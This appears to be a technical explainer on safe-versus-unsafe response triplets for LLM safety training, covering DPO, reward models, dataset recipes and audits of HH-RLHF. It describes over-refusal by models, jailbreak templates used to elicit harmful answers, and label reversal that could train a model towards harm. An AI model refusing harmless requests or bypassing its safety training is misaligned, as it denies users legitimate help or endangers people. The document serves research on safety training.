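# Safe and unsafe response pairs as preference data for the safety training of language models

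## What a safe-versus-unsafe triplet is and where it enters training

After pretraining, its first and longest phase of training, a large language model can continue almost any text, including one that opens with a request for help in hurting somebody. Developers then turn it into an assistant through a series of shorter phases called post-training. Part of post-training is safety training, which teaches the assistant which requests to decline and how. Developers commonly do this with triplets, each consisting of a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. They adjust the model, or a second model that will grade it, until it favours the safe answer.

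### The triplet and its mirror image

In a mild example, a user suspects their partner of an affair and asks how to secretly read the partner's private messages. The safe response briefly refuses, citing the partner's privacy, and offers help with the underlying worry, perhaps with how to raise the suspicion in conversation. The unsafe response gives the steps. In preference training, the safe response is called "chosen" and the unsafe one "rejected", and training should make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

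In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) formally define the triplet as a prompt x with a "safety-accepted" and a "safety-rejected" response, and they collected 47,077 of them. Their definition requires only that the accepted response be more harmless than the other, so both can be harmful. *Suan* (2026), a paper on DPO-style safety training, instead starts from a yes/no safety label on every response and uses those labels to decide which response in a pair is preferred. A triplet in the strict sense has one safe response and one unsafe response. This matters because a model that trains on two harmful answers can learn which is less harmful without learning anything about declining.

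A harmless request can share most of its wording with the earlier question. For example, a user who has bought a new phone might ask how to read their own old messages on it. In this triplet, the full answer is the chosen response and a refusal on privacy grounds is the rejected one.

| Request | Full answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a partner's messages in secret | Rejected (harmful compliance) | Chosen |
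| Read one's own messages on a new phone | Chosen | Rejected (over-refusal) |

The words "safe" and "unsafe" don't describe the own-phone pair well. Refusing to help someone with their own messages is useless but endangers nobody, and a safety classifier (a model trained to detect unsafe text) would label the refusal safe. The safety score that Alami and colleagues use also counts a response as safe unless it falls into one of six categories of harm, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Ranking answers by safety alone will therefore never produce this kind of pair. It has to be built deliberately, as in the recipe in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which pairs safe prompts with an ordinary answer as chosen and an over-refusal as rejected.

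Including harmless prompts is not enough by itself to discourage needless refusals. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open language models for Portuguese, describes a preference set with both harmless and harmful requests, but the rejected response to each harmless request is a smaller model's attempt. Such pairs teach the model to answer better, but they don't directly train it to avoid refusing.

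### Why one half is not enough

A safety-trained model can fail by answering a request that the developer's policy says should go unanswered (harmful compliance) or by declining a harmless one (over-refusal). Suppose the training set holds only triplets like the one about the partner's phone, where the chosen response declines and the rejected one complies. The rule "always decline" then sorts every pair correctly, as does the intended rule, "decline when the request is harmful", and the blanket rule is simpler. Pairs about the user's own phone distinguish the two rules because the chosen response complies, so a model that always declines gets every one of them wrong.

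Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure at all. They attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness. A flat "I can't answer that" scores well on hostile prompts and is much easier to learn than being helpful. They partly remedied the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

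The opposite imbalance fails too. When Bai and colleagues trained scoring models mainly on helpfulness comparisons or mainly on harmlessness comparisons, each did much worse than chance on the other kind. Scoring models trained on a mixture handled both kinds. The helpfulness data came from ordinary requests for assistance, not from look-alikes, so this result is good evidence for mixing but only indirect evidence for the mirrored pair.

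Over-refusal has persisted since those first models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes it as a frequent result of safety training, and adds that having a model reason about a request before answering only partly reduces it.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation may come next, training the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. This is most often done by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *RISA* (2026) describes as learning from the pairs through a classification objective, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward model or another grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

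SFT comes early because RL methods that compare a model's attempts need some attempts to score better than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from RL post-training, describes a model that was learning to use a search tool. Its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave RL a difference to learn from. Similarly, in safety training, if a model gives the steps for reading the partner's messages in all sixteen of its attempts, all sixteen receive the same low score, and RL has no better attempt to reinforce.

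Developers now leave out preference optimisation more readily than any other stage. According to *What Broke & Why*, they often skip it for reasoning and agent work and go straight from an instruction-following model to RL. NVIDIA followed SFT with RL on tasks with checkable answers, then RL from human feedback, then a second round on the checkable tasks. It also tried DPO but did not rely on it in the released model because RL had performed comparably. Triplets are still used because DPO is only one of their three uses.

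### Three uses of the same data

Triplets train the model directly when they are used as DPO pairs. Alami and colleagues trained Falcon 11B, an open model, on their triplets with DPO and a range of related methods. With plain DPO, the share of safe responses on a benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 64.42% to 99.30%, and the success rate of adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, fell from 45.60% to 1.04%. Accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems dropped from 1.2% to 0.4%. They interpret this as a loss of general ability, though the model could hardly solve the problems before DPO. Neither safety figure measures over-refusal, so the gain could include an unknown amount of it.

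Triplets can also be used to train a reward model, a separate model meant to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the language model. NVIDIA trained a reward model on its two-sided pairs, mixed with general data on which answers people find more helpful.

A triplet also supplies a prompt for RL. Once they had a scoring model, Bai and colleagues took the 137,000 prompts from their comparisons, added 369,000 written by a language model, and had the assistant write new responses to all of them. These replace the two old responses in each triplet, which makes the training on-policy, meaning that it corrects text the model actually produces. Some developers use a judge, a language model prompted to label responses, instead of a reward model. For the judge in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, only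 the prompt remains from the triplet, marked as harmful or harmless.

### What the rejected response adds

Imitating safe answers through SFT may not make unsafe ones less likely. SFT raises the probability of the example response, so the total probability of all other responses must fall, but SFT does not control which ones become less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about the partner's phone with a proper refusal 30% of the time, gives the steps 20% of the time, and says something vague or evasive the other 50%. SFT could raise the refusal to 45% by reducing only the vague answers. The loss would improve, but the model would still give the steps 20% of the time. Including the steps in the loss as a rejected response lets training reduce their probability directly.

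NVIDIA used preference pairs to reduce a behaviour that was a nuisance rather than a harm. After SFT, its model still tried to call tools it had not been given in 8.33% of answers on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The developers sampled 32 answers to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems and built about 50,000 pairs from them. In one part of the data, they marked answers with undeclared tool calls as rejected. Fifty steps of DPO reduced the rate to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. Training on pairs can therefore largely remove a habit that remains after SFT. The result does not isolate the rejected responses as the cause, because the training also included a small imitation term and NVIDIA reports no comparison run that imitated the chosen answers alone.

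How the loss uses the rejected response matters as much as whether there is one. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen response with a penalty on the odds of the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it doesn't measure change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. Alami and colleagues raised Falcon to 99.30% with DPO, but ORPO on the same triplets reached only 66.35%, barely above the starting point. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ORPO with plain SFT and with SFT on written-out safety reasoning, in three open models of eight to nine billion parameters. They found that the training method, as well as the data, changes how a model computes a refusal internally. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

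A rejected response shows a model what to avoid but not what a good refusal looks like, and no loss function changes that. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem because their crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the conversations became more harmful and contained few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request. The parts of a good refusal, such as the offer to help with the worry about the partner, have to come from the chosen response.

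### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on comparisons, developers need a formula that connects scores with preferences. Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model. Each response receives a score r, and the probability that the safe response wins the comparison depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(safe preferred) = σ(r_safe − r_unsafe), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

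The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss −ln P, which is small when the model gives the observed preference a high probability.

Suppose a reward model scores the refusal about the partner's phone at 1.2 and the steps at −0.8. The difference is 2.0, so the probability P that the refusal is preferred is σ(2.0) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, P would be 0.50 and the loss 0.69. With the two scores swapped, P falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so it is about seven times as large for the swapped pair as for the correctly ordered one (0.88 against 0.12). Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

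The 0.88 is also a prediction that people will prefer the refusal in 88% of such comparisons. Bai and colleagues checked such predictions against their crowdworkers' choices. Scoring models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scored response somewhat more often than the formula predicted.

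The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Any pair that differs by 2, such as 11.2 and 9.2, gives the same probability of 0.88 and the same loss. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank two responses without containing a threshold at which a response becomes unsafe. Separate safe/unsafe labels, such as those *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) attaches to each response, can supply that threshold. DPO uses the same formula but computes the scores from the model being trained and its reference model.

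### From human comparisons to judged reinforcement learning

In 2022, Bai and colleagues and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* both had people provoke a model and pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn, then trained scoring models on those picks. *BeaverTails* (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for safety, and treated any ranking that put an unsafe answer above a safe one as a logical error. In 2024, Ji and colleagues released separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, with safety labels on 265,000 question–answer pairs. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA was using models to generate both responses in each pair, including over-refusals. Synthetic pairs remained in use in 2026, with roughly 28,000 in *Tucano 2 Cool*, while Reflection AI had a judge score its model's own responses during RL. The judge passed refusals of harmful requests and failed refusals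 of harmless ones.

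## Building the triplets: prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses

In December 2025 NVIDIA published the recipe for the safety pairs behind Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model with 31.6 billion parameters. It goes from raw prompts to finished triplets in six steps:

1. Collect harmful prompts from four existing datasets. Two cover kinds of harmful content, and two cover jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.
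2. Add safe prompts from one of the same datasets.
3. Have a model write a safe response to each harmful prompt, under added instructions that fit the refusal to the kind of harm.
4. Obtain unsafe responses to the same prompt, either by asking plainly or by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template, and keep only the harmful ones, with a safety classifier to detect them.
5. Have a model answer each safe prompt normally, then have it refuse the same prompt under an instruction to refuse. The answer becomes the chosen response and the over-refusal becomes the rejected one.
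6. Generate responses with five different open models, filter them, and draw one chosen and one rejected response at random for each prompt.

These pairs were used to train a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before it scores them, and not to train Nemotron directly. Most of the experiments below on who should write the responses instead used DPO, which trains a model directly on the pairs.

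### Where the prompts come from

NVIDIA took its content prompts from its own Nemotron Content Safety v2 and from a dataset by the synthetic-data company Gretel. The Gretel dataset (2024) already contained 8,361 complete triplets, each with safety scores, a judge's reasoning and an estimate of the probability of harm, but NVIDIA used only the prompts and generated new responses. A prompt can be used under any policy, unlike a ready-made refusal, which reflects the policy and tone of whoever wrote it.

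Collections of harmful prompts tend to cover categories unevenly. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a safety dataset for models that take images as well as text. Violence and physical harm account for 34% of its unsafe queries, privacy for 2.4% and intellectual property for 0.4% (103 queries). Models trained on it still scored higher than models trained on four rival datasets in all six categories of a separate benchmark, including privacy and self-harm. Some imbalance therefore seems tolerable, though results from six categories can't show this for every small category among the dataset's twelve.

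Besides topic, *TRIDENT* varies the wording of its prompts, the malicious intent behind them and the jailbreak tactic. It pairs each harmful instruction with only a safe response, so its data suit SFT, and each example would need an unsafe response to become a triplet. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, had a 20% lower attack success rate after training on 18,773 of these examples than after training on the best competing dataset.

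Harmful prompts can also be generated from existing harmful text. In *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) trained LLaMA, an early open model, on conversations to predict the instruction from the response. They then gave it hate speech, sexual content, and posts about illegal activity and self-harm, and it wrote a request that each text could answer. The text became the unsafe response. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each request was unsafe to answer and discarded those that were not.

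This yields prompts as varied as the things people post online, but the filter discards many of them. It kept 65% of the requests derived from hate speech and only 28% of those derived from self-harm posts, perhaps because many messages from people in distress yield questions that a model should answer. The finished set held 10,254 triplets. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found all three parts valid in 96%.

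Prompts become less useful as models improve, because a model that refuses every prompt in a set produces no failures to learn from. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes building prompts for a later model's RL stage by automatically rewriting jailbreak prompts against an early version of that model and keeping the rewrites that often succeeded.

### Harmless prompts and look-alikes

NVIDIA's safe prompts share a source with some of its harmful ones. This helps keep the two groups similar in writing style, so that a model cannot use style to tell which requests to refuse. The recipe for Nemotron 3 Super keeps all four sources of harmful prompts and adds synthetic prompts meant to provoke over-refusals, demographic bias or the reproduction of copyrighted text.

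Disguised requests raise a further problem. Many jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a story or a role, so a training set full of them associates stories with refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) deals with this in WildJailbreak, a training set that crosses harmful and harmless requests with direct and disguised wording. The question about a partner's phone would appear in it like this:

| | Direct | Disguised |
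|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I secretly read my partner's messages? | Write a story in which a character explains how she secretly reads her partner's messages. |
| Harmless | How do I read my old messages on my new phone? | Write a story in which a character explains how she moved her messages to a new phone. |

GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful prompts. Some of the direct harmless prompts use the vocabulary of unsafe requests. The researchers then disguised both groups with jailbreak tactics collected from real use, which produced four types of prompt. A model trained on only three of these types could still learn a bad rule. For example, without the disguised harmless prompts, "refuse anything inside a story" would fit the data perfectly.

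WildJailbreak pairs each disguised harmful prompt with the response to its direct version. This avoids generating another response and ties the existing one to the underlying request. However, the response may not address the story around that request.

Wu and colleagues built the tightest look-alikes. They kept the text of a query fixed and changed only the image, so that one version is safe and the other unsafe. A question about planning an event, for instance, may be harmless by itself and harmful next to a photograph of a riot. The procedure had four parts:

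1. A vision-language model wrote queries for selected images, and the researchers discarded any query whose text was already risky by itself.
2. An image-editing model changed the picture so that the verdict on the whole query should flip.
3. The first model checked each edit for errors and visible artefacts.
4. Three judge models voted on both versions, and a pair survived only if the majority found one safe and the other unsafe.

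This produced 10,115 pairs, which make up 20,230 of the dataset's 53,101 queries. Some edits made a safe image risky and others made a risky image safe. If every edit had made a safe image risky, a model could have learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of danger.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the image mattered in their dataset and in older ones. A judge scored queries for safety from 1 to 5, first from the text alone and then with the image. In two older datasets, adding the image changed the average score by about 0.2. In their contrasting pairs, the text alone scored 3.84, the safe image raised this to 4.26, and the risky image lowered it to 2.51. A model trained on the older datasets could often judge the request from the text alone.

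The contrasting pairs also improved the trained model. When the researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, without the pairs, its balance between safety and over-refusal was worse. That run also dropped a loss term that uses the pairs, so the decline could be due to the missing data, the missing loss term or both. In two further runs, the researchers kept the loss term but replaced the contrasting image with a random crop of the original. The balance was again worse, which indicates that the content of the contrasting images made a difference.

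In text, a small change in wording can serve a similar purpose to swapping the picture, as in the pair about the partner's phone and one's own. This method also suits a policy that forbids only part of a topic. For example, a policy might bar help with installing spyware on another adult's phone but allow questions about how spyware works, how to find it and what the law says. The prompt set then needs both forbidden and allowed requests about spyware. If the harmless prompts are about cooking and holidays, the model isn't trained to tell the two apart and may refuse the entire topic.

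Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of safety and general examples because training on safety data alone made models refuse too often. Safe queries make up 46% of ContraSafe-VL. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% while training a small Brazilian model to refuse. Over-refusal did not change steadily with the share, and the curve bent at 40–50%. Because they used SFT on ordinary instructions, this figure is only a rough guide for triplets and gives little evidence about look-alikes.

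The size of the dataset also affects both safety and over-refusal. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 1,000 examples from ContraSafe-VL had an average safety score of 87.9 and an over-refusal rate of 4.1%. With 20,000 examples, safety rose to 95.9 and over-refusal to 8.9%. With the full dataset, safety rose only to 96.9, but over-refusal fell to 6.3%. A developer who stopped at 20,000 examples because safety had levelled off would have missed this drop in over-refusal.

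### Writing the safe response

The simplest safe response is a fixed sentence. Shi and colleagues used "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" as the chosen response for every prompt and compared it with responses written by GPT-4. They trained Alpaca, an early open assistant, on each version of the data and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 900 harmful prompts from three sources.

| Share of answers judged safe | Fixed apology | GPT-4 responses |
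|---|---|---|
| Prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Prompts from *BeaverTails* | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Held-out prompts from SAFER-INSTRUCT | 96.7% | 73.0% |
| Average | 95.0% | 85.9% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the last set of prompts, on which GPT-4 answered safely only 59.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sometimes wrote harmful text, or wrote mild answers that taught Alpaca that answering was acceptable. The test also favours the apology, because an apology can't be harmful whatever the question. On a test of general conversation, the two versions scored almost the same, 4.63 and 4.78 out of 10, so blanket refusal is unlikely. But that test does not measure how often they refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

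A flat refusal also gives the user no explanation or help. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own data, because a person who gets no explanation may rephrase the request in a more harmful way. An explained refusal gives the reason, and partial help addresses whatever part of the request is harmless, such as the worry behind the question about the partner's phone.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA added instructions that steer the model towards refusals that keep the user engaged and vary with the kind of harm, such as pointing to suicide-prevention helplines when a prompt is about self-harm. The classifier then removes any response that is still unsafe.

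The recipe for Nemotron 3 Super turns these templates into an explicit choice of response mode for each prompt. The system bases this choice on the prompt's metadata, its harm category and the outputs of several small classifiers, which check for features such as signs of self-harm risk, the targeting of a demographic group or hidden adversarial instructions. One mode offers supportive resources, another refuses with a brief explanation, and a third answers the benign part of the request and ignores the malicious part.

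A model then writes a short reasoning trace on why the request might be unsafe and what limits apply, followed by an answer based on that trace. The answer should follow the policy without lecturing the user about it. Choosing the mode before generation, rather than leaving the choice to the generator, helps keep responses to similar prompts consistent. If such prompts sometimes receive a refusal and sometimes partial help, a model trained on the chosen responses won't learn a clear rule about which to give.

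*Nemotron 3 Super* describes these responses as SFT data. It lists only human preference data for training the reward model, not the synthetic safety pairs of the earlier recipe. Written principles guide the reward model on safety topics. NVIDIA thus kept and refined the method for writing safe responses, but the pairs are at least less prominent than before.

A partially helpful response is harder to label than a refusal, because it can be mostly fine and still contain one dangerous detail. Safe-completions, which OpenAI uses in RL, rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy.

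### Obtaining the unsafe response

People have already written a great deal of harmful text, and Shi and colleagues used it directly as rejected responses. In their check of 200 triplets, every rejected response was inappropriate. Length did little to distinguish rejected responses from chosen ones, which averaged 79 and 82 tokens respectively. But a hateful forum post doesn't read like an assistant's answer, so making such text less likely may do little to prevent the polite, well-organised harmful answers that an assistant gives.

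A model with less safety training produces unsafe answers in the right form. Commercial models often refuse to help, so Wu and colleagues used open models to write and edit their queries. However, a weaker model's answers may also be worse in ways unrelated to safety.

The model's own failures are the most relevant unsafe responses, because they are what training has to remove. But a model that is already fairly safe produces few of them. If it complies with 2% of harmful prompts, sampling one response to each of 10,000 such prompts gives about 200 unsafe responses. Sampling sixteen responses per prompt would produce at least one failure on about 2,800 prompts if failures were independent. In practice, failures tend to cluster on the same prompts, so the number would be lower.

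NVIDIA's jailbreak templates get around this scarcity. They also require the filter in step 4, because a model may still refuse. Without the filter, that refusal would go in the rejected column, and training would make correct refusals less likely.

Wu and colleagues do not require the rejected response to be unsafe. They collected one response from each of nine models and scored each for harmlessness and helpfulness. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other eight as the rejected one. Many of these pairs probably contain two safe responses, and so train a model to give the more useful response rather than to recognize when to decline.

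For safe prompts, the rejected response should be an over-refusal. Shi and colleagues attached randomly chosen refusals from the harmful half of their data to harmless prompts. A refusal borrowed from another question may be recognisable because it doesn't fit the prompt. NVIDIA has a model refuse the actual prompt, which gives a relevant and plausible over-refusal, closer to the mistake that training should correct.

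### One generator or several

NVIDIA used five generators "to ensure diversity". A single model has one way of refusing and one of complying, so a reward model trained only on its responses may misjudge responses written differently.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such variety makes models safer. They used six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on response pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. They kept the prompts the same across runs and varied the source of the responses. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

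| Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean attack success over six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Preferred in the original human-labelled pair | Other response in that pair | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
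| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Preferred in the original human-labelled pair | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Pairs written entirely by the model itself gave the lowest attack success in all six models. Using a stronger model's answer as the chosen response gave some of the worst results. The effect was specific to safety, since the source of the responses hardly changed the scores on five general benchmarks when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts.

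But the bottom three rows differ from the top row in more than authorship. In those runs, the model wrote the rejected responses, and nothing ensured that they were unsafe. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, some of them were presumably decent refusals. The runs therefore both use two authors and lack safety labels, and the figures can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The eleven-model pool is a fairer comparison with NVIDIA's design, because a reward model selected both responses. Here the advantage of self-generated pairs is much smaller, at 15 percentage points for Llama 2, 14 for Llama 3.1 and 10 for Qwen 2.5. For the other three models it is only two or three points, or two or three answers out of 100 test prompts.

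A cruder measure in the same experiment, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, reverses the order. By this count, pooled responses do better on five models and tie on the sixth, with a mean attack success rate of 36% against 54% for models trained on their own responses. The models trained on their own responses gave more answers that contained no stock refusal but that GPT-4o did not rate as fully harmful. GPT-4o's rating of the content is the better measure of harm, but the disagreement suggests that the two kinds of data changed how the models refuse as well as how often.

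### How style, length or authorship can replace safety

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason. Suppose GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The responses would differ in vocabulary, layout, length and fluency as well as safety. Training could then reduce the loss by shifting the small model towards GPT-4o's phrasing, without changing which requests it answers.

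Such a shortcut also leaves little gradient for learning about safety. If a difference in style raises the predicted probability that the chosen response wins to 0.99, the gradient on that pair is one-fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, even if the model has learned nothing about safety from it.

Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the attack success rate stayed high. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the pairs were self-generated.

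Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the safe and unsafe responses were moderately separable. When the classifier could barely tell them apart, the safety difference was probably too weak or inconsistent to learn from.

Wang and colleagues tested three obvious candidates for the shortcut, and neither length, format nor relevance explained the failure on its own. Their initial pairs, with a human-preferred response as chosen and the model's own as rejected, gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths brought it to 49%, removing formatting artefacts raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. The shortcut explanation fits the loss curves and the classifier, but the cue remains unidentified.

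Authorship can help predict the labels even when every generator contributes both chosen and rejected responses. Suppose models A and B write equally many of the chosen responses, but A is the safer model and writes only 10% of the unsafe ones. With random pairing, the rule "prefer A's style" is right in 45% of pairs and wrong in 5%. It doesn't help in the other 50%, where both responses have the same author. Guessing on those pairs brings the total accuracy to 70%, without using any information about safety.

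NVIDIA's random draw is vulnerable to this leak if its five generators differ in how readily they comply. Taking the best and worst responses from a pool probably makes the leak worse, since capable models will write many of the best responses and weak models many of the worst.

NVIDIA's over-refusal pairs address a different cue by preventing an apology alone from predicting the label. The jailbreak templates may leave other traces, such as an unusual writing voice that appears only in rejected responses.

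### The evidence for different authors

Two years before Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, using their own triplets and Anthropic's human-labelled data. Adding DPO raised the share of safe answers from 68.8% to 85.9% on their own data, but only from 70.9% to 71.8% on Anthropic's. They speculated that one model had written both responses in each of Anthropic's pairs, making the responses too similar for a model to learn much from them. Their own pairs combined a GPT-4 response with harmful text written by humans.

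The gain was 15 points on each of the two outside test sets and 21 points on their own, so it extended beyond prompts like those in their training data. *More is Less* implies that pairs with such different authors should have been close to the worst possible choice.

But the two datasets differ in more than authorship. In Shi and colleagues' triplets, the chosen response is nearly always a refusal and the rejected one is always harmful. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two replies that could both be acceptable or both be harmful. This clearer difference in safety could explain the larger gain just as well as the difference in authors. The researchers did not test a version of their triplets with a single author, which would have separated the two explanations.

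Training on self-generated pairs can also fail. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times on their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian models, and each time the model went on complying with harmful requests. One attempt used ready-made pairs from a Portuguese corpus, and another used the model's own (on-policy) responses. In one case the training margin became perfect while the model's answers did not change. They eventually made the model safe with SFT on dedicated safety examples. Models this small may respond differently, but the episode shows that a model can reach a perfect margin on the training pairs without behaving more safely.

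These results favour self-generated responses for DPO, provided that the chosen response is clearly safer than the rejected one. The weakest design pairs a strong model's answers with those of the model being trained, and labels each answer safe or unsafe according to which model wrote it. There is less evidence for NVIDIA's use, where the pairs trained a reward model. A reward model has to score text from a model that changes throughout RL, so a variety of generators may help more there than in DPO. NVIDIA reports no comparison with a single generator.

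A developer could keep all five generators and still reduce the authorship cue by using the same generator for both responses to each prompt. The two responses would then share a vocabulary and level of fluency, while the dataset as a whole stayed varied. None of these experiments tested this.

### Storing harmful text

A two-sided rejected column contains both over-refusals and harmful answers. The over-refusals endanger nobody, so only the harmful answers need special care, because a filter has selected them for being harmful and they sit next to the questions they answer.

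Gretel released its triplets under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download and reuse them. Shi and colleagues instead required users to sign a data-use agreement, partly because text collected from social media can contain sensitive personal information about the people who wrote it.

Redacting rejected responses is difficult because DPO needs the complete response to compute its probability. If a developer blacked out the dangerous details, DPO would train the model against the redaction marks. Personal details are an exception, since a developer can replace names and addresses with invented ones before training without losing anything the model should learn. Most other uses of the data don't require the full rejected response. A reviewer who checks the balance of categories needs only the prompts and labels, and documentation can describe a rejected response without printing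 it. Developers can therefore keep the harmful responses in a separate file with tighter access.

Access limits also matter because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with the triplets could reverse the labels and train a model towards harmful answers.

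## Labelling: what "chosen" and "rejected" should mean

A label can be relative, recording which response in a pair is less harmful, or absolute, recording whether each response is safe. Suppose a model answers the question about a partner's messages twice, once with complete steps and once with a step missing. A relative label makes the incomplete answer the chosen response, although it is still harmful compliance. Absolute labels mark both responses as unsafe, so a developer can see that neither should be chosen.

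### How HH-RLHF collected its labels

HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected in 2022, uses relative labels. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each two, so "chosen" means only that the worker judged the other reply more harmful. Anthropic didn't define harm for the workers, hoping that a large and varied set of intuitions would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

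Workers also marked how strongly they preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a comparison about a violent crime counts as much as one about a rude joke. The labels also don't show whether the chosen reply was acceptable in itself. The final dataset had about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons and 118,000 helpfulness comparisons.

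The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would have given 50%. Anthropic had selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and at one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. In an early trial, Anthropic instead asked workers to pick the least harmful reply, but this also caused errors because people trying to provoke harm found it confusing to reward the reply that avoided it.

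### What later audits found

The most detailed audit is by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmlessness data and judged each without comparing it to its rejected counterpart.

| Chosen conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model declines for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
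| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model fails, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model answers the request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement. Acceptable replies would remain a small minority even if the shares were off by several percentage points. Some of the prompts weren't provocative, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

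A ranking can be right even when the chosen response is bad. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo was used to check 2,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The model marked the preference as mismatched in only 18 of them, but it often labelled the chosen response dishonest or potentially harmful.

Very few HH-RLHF pairs are triplets in the strict sense. In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) needed such triplets to train models to reason about safety before answering. They ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on both responses in all 161,000 pairs and kept those with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one. About 1,300 pairs (0.8%) remained. Most of the 161,000 are helpfulness comparisons, which Anthropic never meant as safety data. But even if all 1,300 came from the harmlessness comparisons, they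 would be only about 3% of those comparisons.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the same filter with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, to 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF and 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper gives the share of pairs kept, the share with an unsafe chosen response and the share with a safe rejected one. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| Chosen / rejected | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
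|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Safe / safe | 85.4% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 4.8% | 81.9% |
| Unsafe / safe | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Most HH-RLHF pairs fail the filter because both responses are safe, while most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs fail because both are unsafe.

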